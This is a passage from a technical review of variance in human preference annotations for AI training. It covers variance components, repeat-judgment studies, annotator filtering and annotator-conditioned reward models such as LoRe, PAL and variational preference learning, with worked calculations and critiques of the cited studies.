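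The squared deviations of the pair averages add up to 5. Multiplying by the six ratings per pair and dividing by 3 gives 10. For annotators, the same steps give 2 × 8 / 2 = 8.

Error and interaction also inflate the mean squares for pairs and annotators, so one has to subtract them:

| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | V_e | 1 | 25% |
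| Interaction | 4 | V_e + 2V_g | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Pair | 10 | V_e + 2V_g + 6V_p | 1 | 25% |
| Annotator | 8 | V_e + 2V_g + 8V_a | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Taste is the largest component here, mostly because of pair 4, where Kim twice chose A and the others twice chose B. (Real estimates would need far more than 12 cells.)

### One judgment per cell

Suppose the annotators had rated each pair only once. Kim's first rating of pair 4 would still be surprisingly high, but it could be a lasting preference or a slip. With one rating per cell, g and e always appear as a sum, so the data determine only the total of their variances. Using only the first ratings in the table, that total is 1.9, which could be anything from all taste to all error. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* leaves the interaction out of its model for this reason.

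Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces in two sessions a week apart. Among those asked for their own taste, the artwork itself accounted for 16% of the variance in the art ratings, the rater for 13%, the interaction between the two for 47% and error for 23%. Without the second session, the interaction and error would have merged into a single component of about 69%, and it would have been impossible to tell whether the women had different tastes in abstract art or no firm taste at all. For faces, the face itself accounted for 45% of the variance and the interaction for 26%.

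### Binary choices

Many datasets record only which response the annotator chose. Researchers can then fit a *logistic mixed model*:

P(annotator j chooses A in pair i) = σ(μ + p_i + a_j + g_ij).

The model treats p, a and g as draws from normal distributions and estimates their variances. It has no separate e because the logistic curve supplies the error. This is equivalent to the annotator adding a random error to the sum in brackets and choosing A if the result is above zero. The error comes from a logistic distribution with a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

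This residual variance is fixed by convention rather than estimated, because a choice shows only whether the total was above or below zero. Doubling every effect and every error would leave all the choices unchanged. If only the standard deviation of annotators' errors doubled, the fitted residual variance would stay at 3.29 and the other variance components would shrink to a quarter of their size. For the same reason, an annotator with weak preferences and a careless one can look alike.

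Suppose people split evenly over a pair, have no habits, and their tastes have a variance of 3.29. Taste and error then have equal variance on the hidden scale. An annotator who answers twice gives the same answer about two thirds of the time, while two annotators agree half the time. Repeats are therefore needed to separate taste from error.

### The components of VariErr

Chew and colleagues fitted models of this kind to VariErr, the inference dataset with written explanations. One model uses 7,710 of the four annotators' later judgments about whether an explanation made sense for its label. The total used to calculate the shares below includes the fixed residual.

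| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 17% |
| Person judging | 1.16 | 21% |
| Person who gave the label | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Combination of the two people | 0.23 | 4% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 58% |

Chew and colleagues propose a framework in which a dominant item component suggests that annotators are all aiming at the same truth and that some items are hard. Large components for people, or for combinations of people, suggest that annotators have different but coherent readings. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case.

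The paper's best evidence comes from two other models. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. People who disagreed about an ambiguous item therefore tended to stand by their labels.

The components in the table are weaker evidence. The largest component for people reflects how strict each judge was, which is a general tendency like the annotator effect. The interaction is between two people across all items, so it can't show that someone has a lasting view of a particular item. Such views are in the residual, together with slips. Four people are also very few for estimating how much people vary. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that sparse designs can confound the components, and describe the diagnostic as evidence for lasting differences in interpretation,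 not proof.

### What more annotators, pairs and repeats buy

Once researchers have estimated the components, they can predict how precise a different design would be. Generalizability theory calls this a *decision study*. Suppose the aim is to compare pairs by how strongly the population favours A in each. If n annotators rate every pair r times, the error variance of a pair's average is

V_g / n + V_e / (nr).

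The annotator effect drops out because it shifts every pair equally. With the components from the worked example, the standard errors are:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 annotators, once each | 0.91 |
| 3 annotators, twice each | 0.82 |
| 3 annotators, unlimited repeats | 0.71 |
| 6 annotators, once each | 0.65 |

Six people who each answer once are better than three who each answer any number of times, because repeats reduce only the error, while new annotators also average out differences in taste. Repeats are worth paying for when the aim is to learn what a particular person prefers or to separate V_g from V_e.

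More pairs help with a different question. If A always comes from one language model and B from another, researchers may want the average lead of the first model over all prompts. With m pairs, the variance of that estimate is

V_p / m + V_a / n + V_g / (mn) + V_e / (mnr).

Only adding annotators reduces the second term. With three annotators who each answer once, the standard error is 0.43 for 100 pairs and 0.41 for 1,000. With 30 annotators and 100 pairs, it is 0.17. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that running more items on benchmarks that use AI judges does not reduce the error from a judge's bias towards particular systems.

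Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own benchmark. Three annotators rated how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. A conventional analysis, which applies only to those three people, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly. Leaving out each annotator in turn changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases.

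One reason was that the annotators' tastes differed. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another did not rate longer answers higher. These tastes could be measured without repeat ratings because occasional slips average out over hundreds of ratings, as with the strictness of the DICES raters.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators at the present number of sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. The second result follows from the formula, but the figure of 27 looks too low. Their mean square for models (11.85) is smaller than the one for the interaction between models and annotators (20.25), so the usual estimate of the variance between models is zero. If the true variance is also zero, no number of annotators could rank the models reliably.

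For a fixed number of judgments, using a new annotator each time usually gives the most precise average, but it provides the least information about why people disagree. A practical compromise is to recruit many annotators and have each repeat a small random share of their pairs.

### What agreement statistics leave out

Researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha instead of variance components. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between annotators to the disagreement one would expect if the ratings were shuffled among items. For ratings like those above, with many pairs and annotators, it is approximately

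V_p / (V_p + V_a + V_g + V_e),

which is 1/4 in the worked example. If all 2.5 units of interaction and error were taste, alpha would be 0.25. If they were all error, it would also be 0.25.

Alpha also falls when annotators use the scale differently. In the emoji study, the annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Their ratings correlated at about 0.17, but alpha was only 0.014.

Comparing agreement between people with each person's agreement with themselves helps separate lasting differences between people from noise. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.79 between people and 0.87 between one person's two ratings, so personal taste could explain little of the variation. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62, so lasting differences between people explained much of the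 disagreement.

High reliability can be just as misleading when it describes an average. If two raters' scores correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n raters is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the study by Leder and colleagues, two people's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2. With about 47 raters in each group, the formula gives a reliability of 0.92 for the average ratings, which matches the reported figure. Another group of 47 would produce nearly the same averages, even though people within each group would have quite different tastes.

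The same caution applies to Bradley–Terry scores. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer and fitted a score to each of four positions. When the conversations were split into random halves, the reliability of the overall preference scores was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The average ranking is therefore reproducible, but because there appears to be only one judgment per comparison for each question, the data can't show how many readers would disagree with that ranking or change their minds.

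### Removing noise before scoring a classifier

Estimates of within-person noise can also change how researchers evaluate AI systems. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions, such as whether a comment is toxic. Comparing the decisions with the majority label would ignore the minority, but using every recorded label would count annotators' slips against the classifier. The researchers therefore estimated each annotator's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

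Gordon and colleagues apply the true-and-error calculation to a whole dataset. Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, includes about 100,000 repeated judgments. They grouped the comments by how evenly annotators had split and measured how often people contradicted themselves in each group. In one group the rate was 29.1%. Solving 2q(1 − q) = 0.291 gives q = 0.176, the chance that a label in that group is not the annotator's primary one.

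If 60% of annotators called a comment in that group toxic, the estimated share with "toxic" as their primary label is

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65.

The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic, which does not follow from its formula. If q is larger than the minority's share, the method treats the whole minority as noise.

Gordon and colleagues then scored a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The hypothetical classifier scored 1.0 against majority labels, 0.697 against all the raw labels, and 0.734 against the estimated primary labels. Removing the noise recovered only a small part of the loss, which suggests that most of the loss came from lasting disagreement. A real classifier fell from 0.973 to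 0.726.

Gordon and colleagues could partly check the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times. Treating that person's most common answer as the truth, they found that the correction moved the ROC AUC only 35.5% of the way from its uncorrected value to the ideal one. The correction also treats someone who would choose "toxic" 55% of the time the same as someone who always would, though they acknowledge that the first person might accept either decision.

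For datasets without repeats, one method is to predict each person's labels from those of people with similar patterns and count incorrect predictions as noise. This confounds interaction with error, because a lasting view that few others share is also hard to predict. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, the method estimated average noise at 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated judgments.

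*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) gives each annotator a separate error rate, because careless annotators make items look more ambiguous than they are. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use annotators' backgrounds to decide which disagreements are systematic. In tests on synthetic data, their model recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation. It would be harder to distinguish an annotator's lasting taste from noise if that taste differed from that of others with the same background and the annotator judged each item only once.

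## What repeated judgments have shown

Few comparison datasets contain deliberate repeats, so researchers have also searched existing data for people who judged nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared ratings that the same person gave for prompts with similar meanings, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), and in PluriHarms, 36% were (240 of 673).

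### What counts as the same judgment

These rates are poor estimates of within-person noise, because many of the paired items were not equivalent. The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers read the prompts and judged only three pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For example, one asked how a named school records grades, while the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. An annotator who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher counted as inconsistent in the first analysis and consistent in the second. This happened in about 106 of the 240 cases.

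For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the reworded version described the goal as maximising power output, and its average rating was 65, compared with 80 for the original. Some of the difference may therefore arise because annotators generally saw the reworded version as less dangerous.

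PRISM has a similar problem. The researchers matched prompts, but participants rated answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. An appendix gives a much higher rate of 55%, based on 43,933 pairs. Most of these are probably pairs of different answers to the same message, since PRISM's 8,011 conversations each have up to four rated answers to the opening message, enough for about 48,000 such pairs. Different ratings are expected in these pairs because participants were supposed to rate better answers higher. The rate also stayed between 54% and 55% however similar the prompts had to be, whereas real inconsistency should become rarer as the items become more alike.

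The 15-point threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. If changes are normally distributed around zero, about a third will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however small the changes are.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A person's answer can change for several reasons, even when the items are identical. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many people had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

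Psychologists such as Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Such a *constructed preference* can depend on the wording, as when people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

The political scientist John Zaller described people as holding many considerations about an issue and answering from a sample of them, which is close to Thurstone's model of a single observer. Suppose 70% of someone's considerations favour answer A. If they follow the first one that comes to mind, they choose A 70% of the time and give different answers on 42% of repeats. If they think of three and follow the majority, they choose A 78% of the time and give different answers on 34% of repeats. Thinking for longer makes them more consistent, even though their considerations haven't changed.

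Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but they accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

Rewording some of the repeated questions in a study could help to separate guessing from preferences that depend on wording. Someone with no preference who guesses evenly should reverse about half their answers whether or not the wording changes. If people reverse 20% of answers with the same wording and 35% with new wording, their preferences depend partly on the wording.

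### The 44 repeated exchanges

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to classify 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given very different ratings to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The ratings were 35 points apart on average. One annotator rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
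| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the ratings were at least 15 points apart, which leaves out everyone who rated a repeated exchange consistently. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate a reversal rate, find stable preferences, or conclude that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes.

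To classify the cases, the researchers also judged whether anyone could reasonably have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Using the type of content to help decide the classification made a strong association likely from the start, though the researchers treat the pattern as support for their taxonomy. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

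Carelessness could explain some cases too. Four of the published examples include a rating of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some annotators may not have moved it.

One also cannot convert these ratings into reversal rates for comparisons. Suppose someone rates two answers 70 and 50 on Monday, then 50 and 30 on Friday. Both ratings fell by 20 points, but the person still prefers the first answer. Someone who rates two answers 51 and 50, then 50 and 51, has changed each rating by only one point but has reversed their preference.

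### Repeating the same comparison

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* directly measured how often people reversed their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

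| First answer | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |

It makes sense that people would repeat strong preferences more often, but this evidence is weak. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The other 32% may include ties as well as reversals, because participants could say that the answers were about the same, and moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as not repeating a preference. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who chose ties at that rate and otherwise guessed would prefer the same answer again 41% of the time, so the 59% for slight preferences is further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

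The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. This is close to the 74% repeat rate, but a model's accuracy could exceed that rate, because a person has two chances to make an error when a choice is repeated and only one in a single recorded choice. If every failure to repeat a choice were a reversal and everyone had the same error rate, that error rate would be 15% under the true-and-error model. A model given each person's true preferences could then predict 85% of recorded choices.

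Longer delays can produce much less agreement, even with an expert. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one reader annotated three Sumerian myths three times each, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The reader divided each myth into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "exchange". Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels.

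The reader had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes between the two readings. In two of the myths, the reader often used the same label both times but started it one step earlier or later. Results from one reader can't show how consistent annotators usually are, but they show that a person's consistency can depend heavily on the question. Shvets notes that researchers rarely measure how well annotators agree with their own earlier answers, and cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues on using such measurements to separate inconsistency from real variation.

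### Comparing repeats with agreement between people

Early work on RLHF usually reported how often annotators agreed with one another. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, disagreed 27.4% of the time. It is tempting to combine this with the 32% of choices that people failed to repeat in the memory study. The first rate minus the second should equal twice Var(p_i), the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing one answer. Here, the difference is

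0.274 − 0.320 = −0.046.

But a variance can't be negative. Taken literally, the result would mean that people agree with strangers more often than with themselves.

The two rates come from different people who judged different pairs with different answer options. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at a time. In the memory study, participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers had selected pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference. People will agree more, both with each other and with their own earlier judgments, on pairs with an obvious winner than on pairs of equally good answers. How researchers count ties also affects both rates.

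*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* allows a fairer comparison. Eight annotators rated how similar the two responses in a pair were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three of their own pairs again with the responses swapped, giving 24 repeats of each type of rating.

| Rating | Same person gave exactly the same rating | Same person's ratings more than 1 point apart | Two people's ratings more than 1 point apart |
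|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 22% |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 19% |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 16% |

None of the 24 repeated judgments changed by a large amount, but the true rate of large changes within one person could still plausibly be as high as 12%. That is below the 22% rate of large differences between people on overall similarity, so the annotators probably differed in how they judged it. But those differences may not have lasted long. At least 12 other pairs came between the original and the repeat. At the average pace, 12 pairs took less than ten minutes, so the annotators may have remembered their first answers. They were also judging similarity, and people may be less consistent about which response they prefer.

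### Repeated gambles

Experiments with gambles have produced far more repeated choices. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) cites studies going back to 1951 in which people often switched their choice when they saw the same pair of gambles again, even within minutes, when nothing relevant to the decision had changed.

Consistent answers can also be mistaken. Birnbaum and Bahra asked 102 students to choose between two urns, each containing 100 tickets:

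- The first had 90 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $14 and 5 worth $12.
- The second had 85 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $90 and 10 worth $12.

Reducing five $96 tickets to $90 and five $14 tickets to $12 turns the first urn into the second, so anyone who wants more money should choose the first. In two versions of this choice, repeated over two sessions a week apart, the median student chose the worse urn 69% of the time. The median estimated error rate was 17%, equivalent to a reversal rate of 28%. After correcting for such errors, the researchers estimated that 39 students preferred the worse urn every time. Those students would appear to have a stable preference on a retest, although they had probably misjudged the odds.

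The same researchers also tested whether preferences were transitive, in three experiments with 136 participants in total. Most of the 102 students took part in the second or third experiment and made both kinds of choice in the same sessions. Each set of gambles had ten different choices, and participants saw each choice twice per block, with the positions swapped. The formula used earlier for changes between sessions can also estimate the share of preferences that changed between blocks.

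| Experiment | Same choice within a block | Same choice in different blocks | Estimated share of preferences that changed | People who reversed all 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 80% | 8% | 10 of 51 |
| 2 | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7 of 43 |
| 3 | 77% | 75% | 4% | 1 of 42 |

The estimates may be slightly low. The positions were swapped within a block but not between blocks, so someone who always pressed the same button when unsure would look less consistent within a block and more consistent between blocks.

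The people who reversed all 20 choices between two blocks had been perfectly consistent within each block. If their answers had been independent coin tosses, the chance of a complete reversal between any two blocks would have been about one in a million, but the three experiments produced 410 such reversals. One participant made 60 consistent choices across three sets of gambles at the end of the first day, then made the opposite choice in all 60 in a session a week later.

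The gambles in each pair had similar expected values, so participants in these cases may have adopted a rule, such as taking the safer gamble, and later switched to another. Each rule would be a constructed preference that lasted for a whole block. Random error explains these cases poorly, and so does guessing each time without a preference. If the comparisons had been repeated only within one block, these people would have appeared to have firm preferences and make no errors.

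### What filtering removes

If inconsistent answers contain little information, developers might want to remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in PluriHarms, using themes such as self-harm and privacy to measure inconsistency without repeated judgments. They calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across random prompts.

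Annotators with above-average ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. The researchers concluded that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive, but careful, repeatable judgments could produce the same pattern.

Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about drugs and five about cooking. Three of the drug prompts are dangerous and two ask how to avoid an overdose. The first annotator gives every drug prompt 80 and every cooking prompt 10. The second gives 80 to the three dangerous prompts and 10 to everything else, so their average rating is 31 instead of 45. For the drug theme, the first annotator's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 1.3, which would count as more variable than random. Yet each annotator might repeat their own ratings exactly if asked again, and the second has read the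 prompts more carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11.

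The paper does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. The figure could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for only about 11% of prompts.

Some verdicts would probably change whichever half of the annotators the researchers removed, because verdicts from panels of five are unstable when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts 48% of the time. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many changes to expect without any filtering for consistency.

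Removing whole annotators can also discard ratings that passed the test, because someone with a high ratio on one theme may have a low one on another. In the researchers' model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance and differences between annotators for only 11%. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

Filtering on real repeats can distort the result in another way. Suppose everyone chooses A with probability 0.7, and a developer keeps only the people who give the same answer twice. Of all annotators, 49% choose A twice and 9% choose B twice, so A's share among those who remain is 49/58, or 84%. The Bradley–Terry gap exactly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.69, because requiring the same answer twice squares the odds, although nobody's preference has become stronger.

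If 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, the same filter leaves those shares unchanged. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 annotators changed their answer, the filter raises A's share from 70% to 75% because people who first chose B were more likely to switch. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. A developer who has collected repeats can use them to estimate the noise without deleting anyone's answers.

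## Fitting reward models that condition on the annotator

When a dataset records which comparisons came from the same person, a developer can keep everyone's answers and fit an *annotator-conditioned reward model*, in which a response's score depends on who is judging it. The main kinds differ in what they allow to vary from person to person.

| Model | Probability that annotator j chooses A over B | What varies |
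|---|---|---|
| Pooled | σ(r_A − r_B) | Nothing |
| Reliability | η_j σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_j) σ(r_B − r_A) | Accuracy, η_j |
| Mixture | σ(r_kA − r_kB), where k is j's type | Type, k |
| Low-rank | σ(w_j · (R_A − R_B)) | Weights, w_j |
| Latent-variable | σ(r(A, z_j) − r(B, z_j)) | Vector, z_j |

In every row, the logistic curve σ supplies the momentary error. Differences in taste enter only in the last three.

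### One ranking, different error rates

Crowd-BT, a 2013 model for crowdsourced comparisons, keeps one score per item and gives each annotator a reliability, η. An annotator with an η of 1 follows the shared scores as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, while one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random and has no influence on the scores.

Estimating η, the probability that an annotator reports the true preference, works well when annotators have the same aim and some are careless. When they fall into camps with consistently opposed preferences, it can do worse than pooling. Suppose 70 people choose A over B, 30 choose B, and the two groups disagree on every other pair too. The best fit gives the 70 an η of 1 and the 30 an η of 0, so it treats the 30 as always reporting the opposite of the truth. Each vote for B then counts as evidence for A, and the scores are as one-sided as if all 100 people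 had chosen A.

### Types of annotator

A mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of several types, and that each type has its own scores. If π_k is the share of type k, the likelihood of all of one annotator's answers is

Σ_k π_k Π_n σ(r_k(chosen_n) − r_k(rejected_n)).

The likelihood multiplies over an annotator's comparisons within each type and then sums over types, so all of a person's answers must come from the same type. The model treats any lasting differences between annotators of the same type as error.

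EM-DPO, the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues tested on simulated personalities, alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, then retrains each type's language model with the annotators weighted by those probabilities.

For example, suppose one type of annotator scores detailed answers 2 points above brief ones, the other scores them 2 points below, and the two types are equally common. If an annotator chooses a detailed answer over a brief one, the odds that they belong to the first type are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. If they do so three times out of three, the odds are about 400 to 1. If the gaps were only half a point, the same three choices would give odds of 4.5 to 1. The number of comparisons needed from each person therefore depends on how large the differences in taste are relative to the noise.

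Raheja and Pochhi present such methods as a response to the limits of anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues object that the algorithm is complex and has no guarantee of finding the right types. The developer also has to choose the number of types, and real tastes may not fall into types.

### Weights and ideal points

Low-rank models let tastes vary continuously. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. They assume every row is a weighted average of a few basic rows. A neural network learns the basic scores, R, from everyone's comparisons, and each person gets a set of weights, w, that are never negative and add up to one. For a new person, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights. With two basic scores, only one number has to be estimated.

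*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the psychologist Clyde Coombs's idea that people prefer whatever lies closest to their ideal point, and models each person's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes. If the prototypes are answers of 100 and 500 words, someone with weights of ¾ and ¼ has an ideal length of 200 words. With length measured in hundreds of words, the squared distance from this ideal is 0.25 for a 150-word answer and 1 for a 300-word answer. Under a logistic curve, the person chooses the shorter answer with probability σ(1 − 0.25), or 68%.

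PAL is closer to LoRe than it looks. For a response at x and an ideal point at a, the score is

−|x − a|² = −|x|² + 2a·x − |a|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison, leaving a score shared by everyone plus a personal weighting of the response's features. A second version of PAL uses only a dot product of this kind, with an ideal point that depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also implements PAL with a dot product.

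PAL stores separate weights for each person in the training data, so adding a new person requires a short fit to find their weights. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoids this extra fit by using a small network to predict the weights instead of storing them.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to infer a person's tastes from a handful of their comparisons. The method works as follows:

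1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. An *encoder* reads several comparisons by one person, including which response they chose, and combines them into a normal distribution over a vector, z.
3. The method draws a z from this distribution and attaches it to the embedding of a new response.
4. A small network turns the result into a reward, r(response, z).

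Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the recorded choices averaged over every possible z, but that average is too hard to compute. The method maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

E_q[log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z))] − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution over z for this person, and p is a fixed distribution, the same for everyone. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective with z added. The second penalizes q for differing from p. This discourages the encoder from treating a few answers as strong evidence of unusual tastes, unless doing so improves predictions enough to offset the penalty.

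When a new person answers a few comparisons, the encoder infers their z from the answers, and the reward model needs no retraining. The encoder also estimates the uncertainty in z, so the developer can choose the questions expected to reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many questions.

For the tests with language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated the users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. In others, each user always preferred the response with the higher score on one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2.

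| Simulated users | Pooled model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two pet lovers, contested pairs only | 63% | 100% |
| Two users, one attribute each | 50% | 75% |
| Four users, one attribute each | 53% | 61% |

The pooled model could not do well in the second row because the researchers had removed every pair on which the two users agreed. Any single score was therefore right for one user and wrong for the other. The users also followed their rules without error, so these results can't show whether the encoder would treat a real person's mistakes as preferences.

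Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. They attribute this to comparisons containing no information about scale, and give the example of rewards of 100 and 50, which fit the data exactly as well as 50 and 0. But those pairs differ only by a constant, so the example shows that the rewards can be shifted, not rescaled. The scale becomes arbitrary when a person is perfectly consistent, because reward gaps of 10 and 50 both predict almost certain choices. To remedy this, they replace each reward with the average predicted probability that the person prefers that response to the others, which is a Borda count for one person and so compresses strong preferences.

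### Results with real annotators

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested these methods on real people from two datasets. PRISM has 1,287 participants with about six conversations each, and Reddit TLDR has 40 annotators who each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries. They trained the models on half of the people, then adapted them to each person in the other half using half of that person's conversations in PRISM, or 50 of their comparisons in Reddit TLDR. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the new people's remaining choices. The Reddit TLDR results are for models trained on up to 150 comparisons from each of the original annotators.

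| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% |

The results varied by about a point between random splits of the data, so there is much evidence of beating pooling only for the last method. Cai and colleagues' meta reward modeling also gives each person weights on shared scores. It trains the starting weights so that one small update from a person's answers improves predictions of that person's other answers. When the researchers removed this training and fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the pooled model's.

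Cai and colleagues report larger gains for a version built on a newer pretrained reward model. Some of that improvement probably comes from the newer model, which was more accurate even before training on these annotators.

The gains are far smaller than the 25 points in the two-user simulation. Chen and colleagues suggest that rigid rubrics remove differences between annotators before anyone can model them. This can't explain the PRISM results, because PRISM had no such rubric. A few conversations may be too little evidence about a person, or much of the variation may be noise that no model could predict.

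Ratings are easier to personalise. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from a pooled reward model's score, r, and predicts person j's rating as

α_j r + β_j.

The offset, β, is higher for people who give generous ratings, and the slope, α, is larger for people whose ratings spread out more as r changes. The method first estimates both numbers from the person's own ratings, then moves them towards the population average. A person's own estimate gets a weight of

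τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points between people and single ratings have an error of 20, five ratings give V = 20²/5 = 80 and a weight of 100/180, or 56%. Twenty ratings raise the weight to 83%.

On PRISM, fitting each rater separately and pulling the fits towards the average reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. This method beat the pooled prediction once a person had supplied five ratings, but did worse at about three. Without the pull towards the average, separate fits needed 20 ratings to match the pooled prediction. The method improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for the rest.

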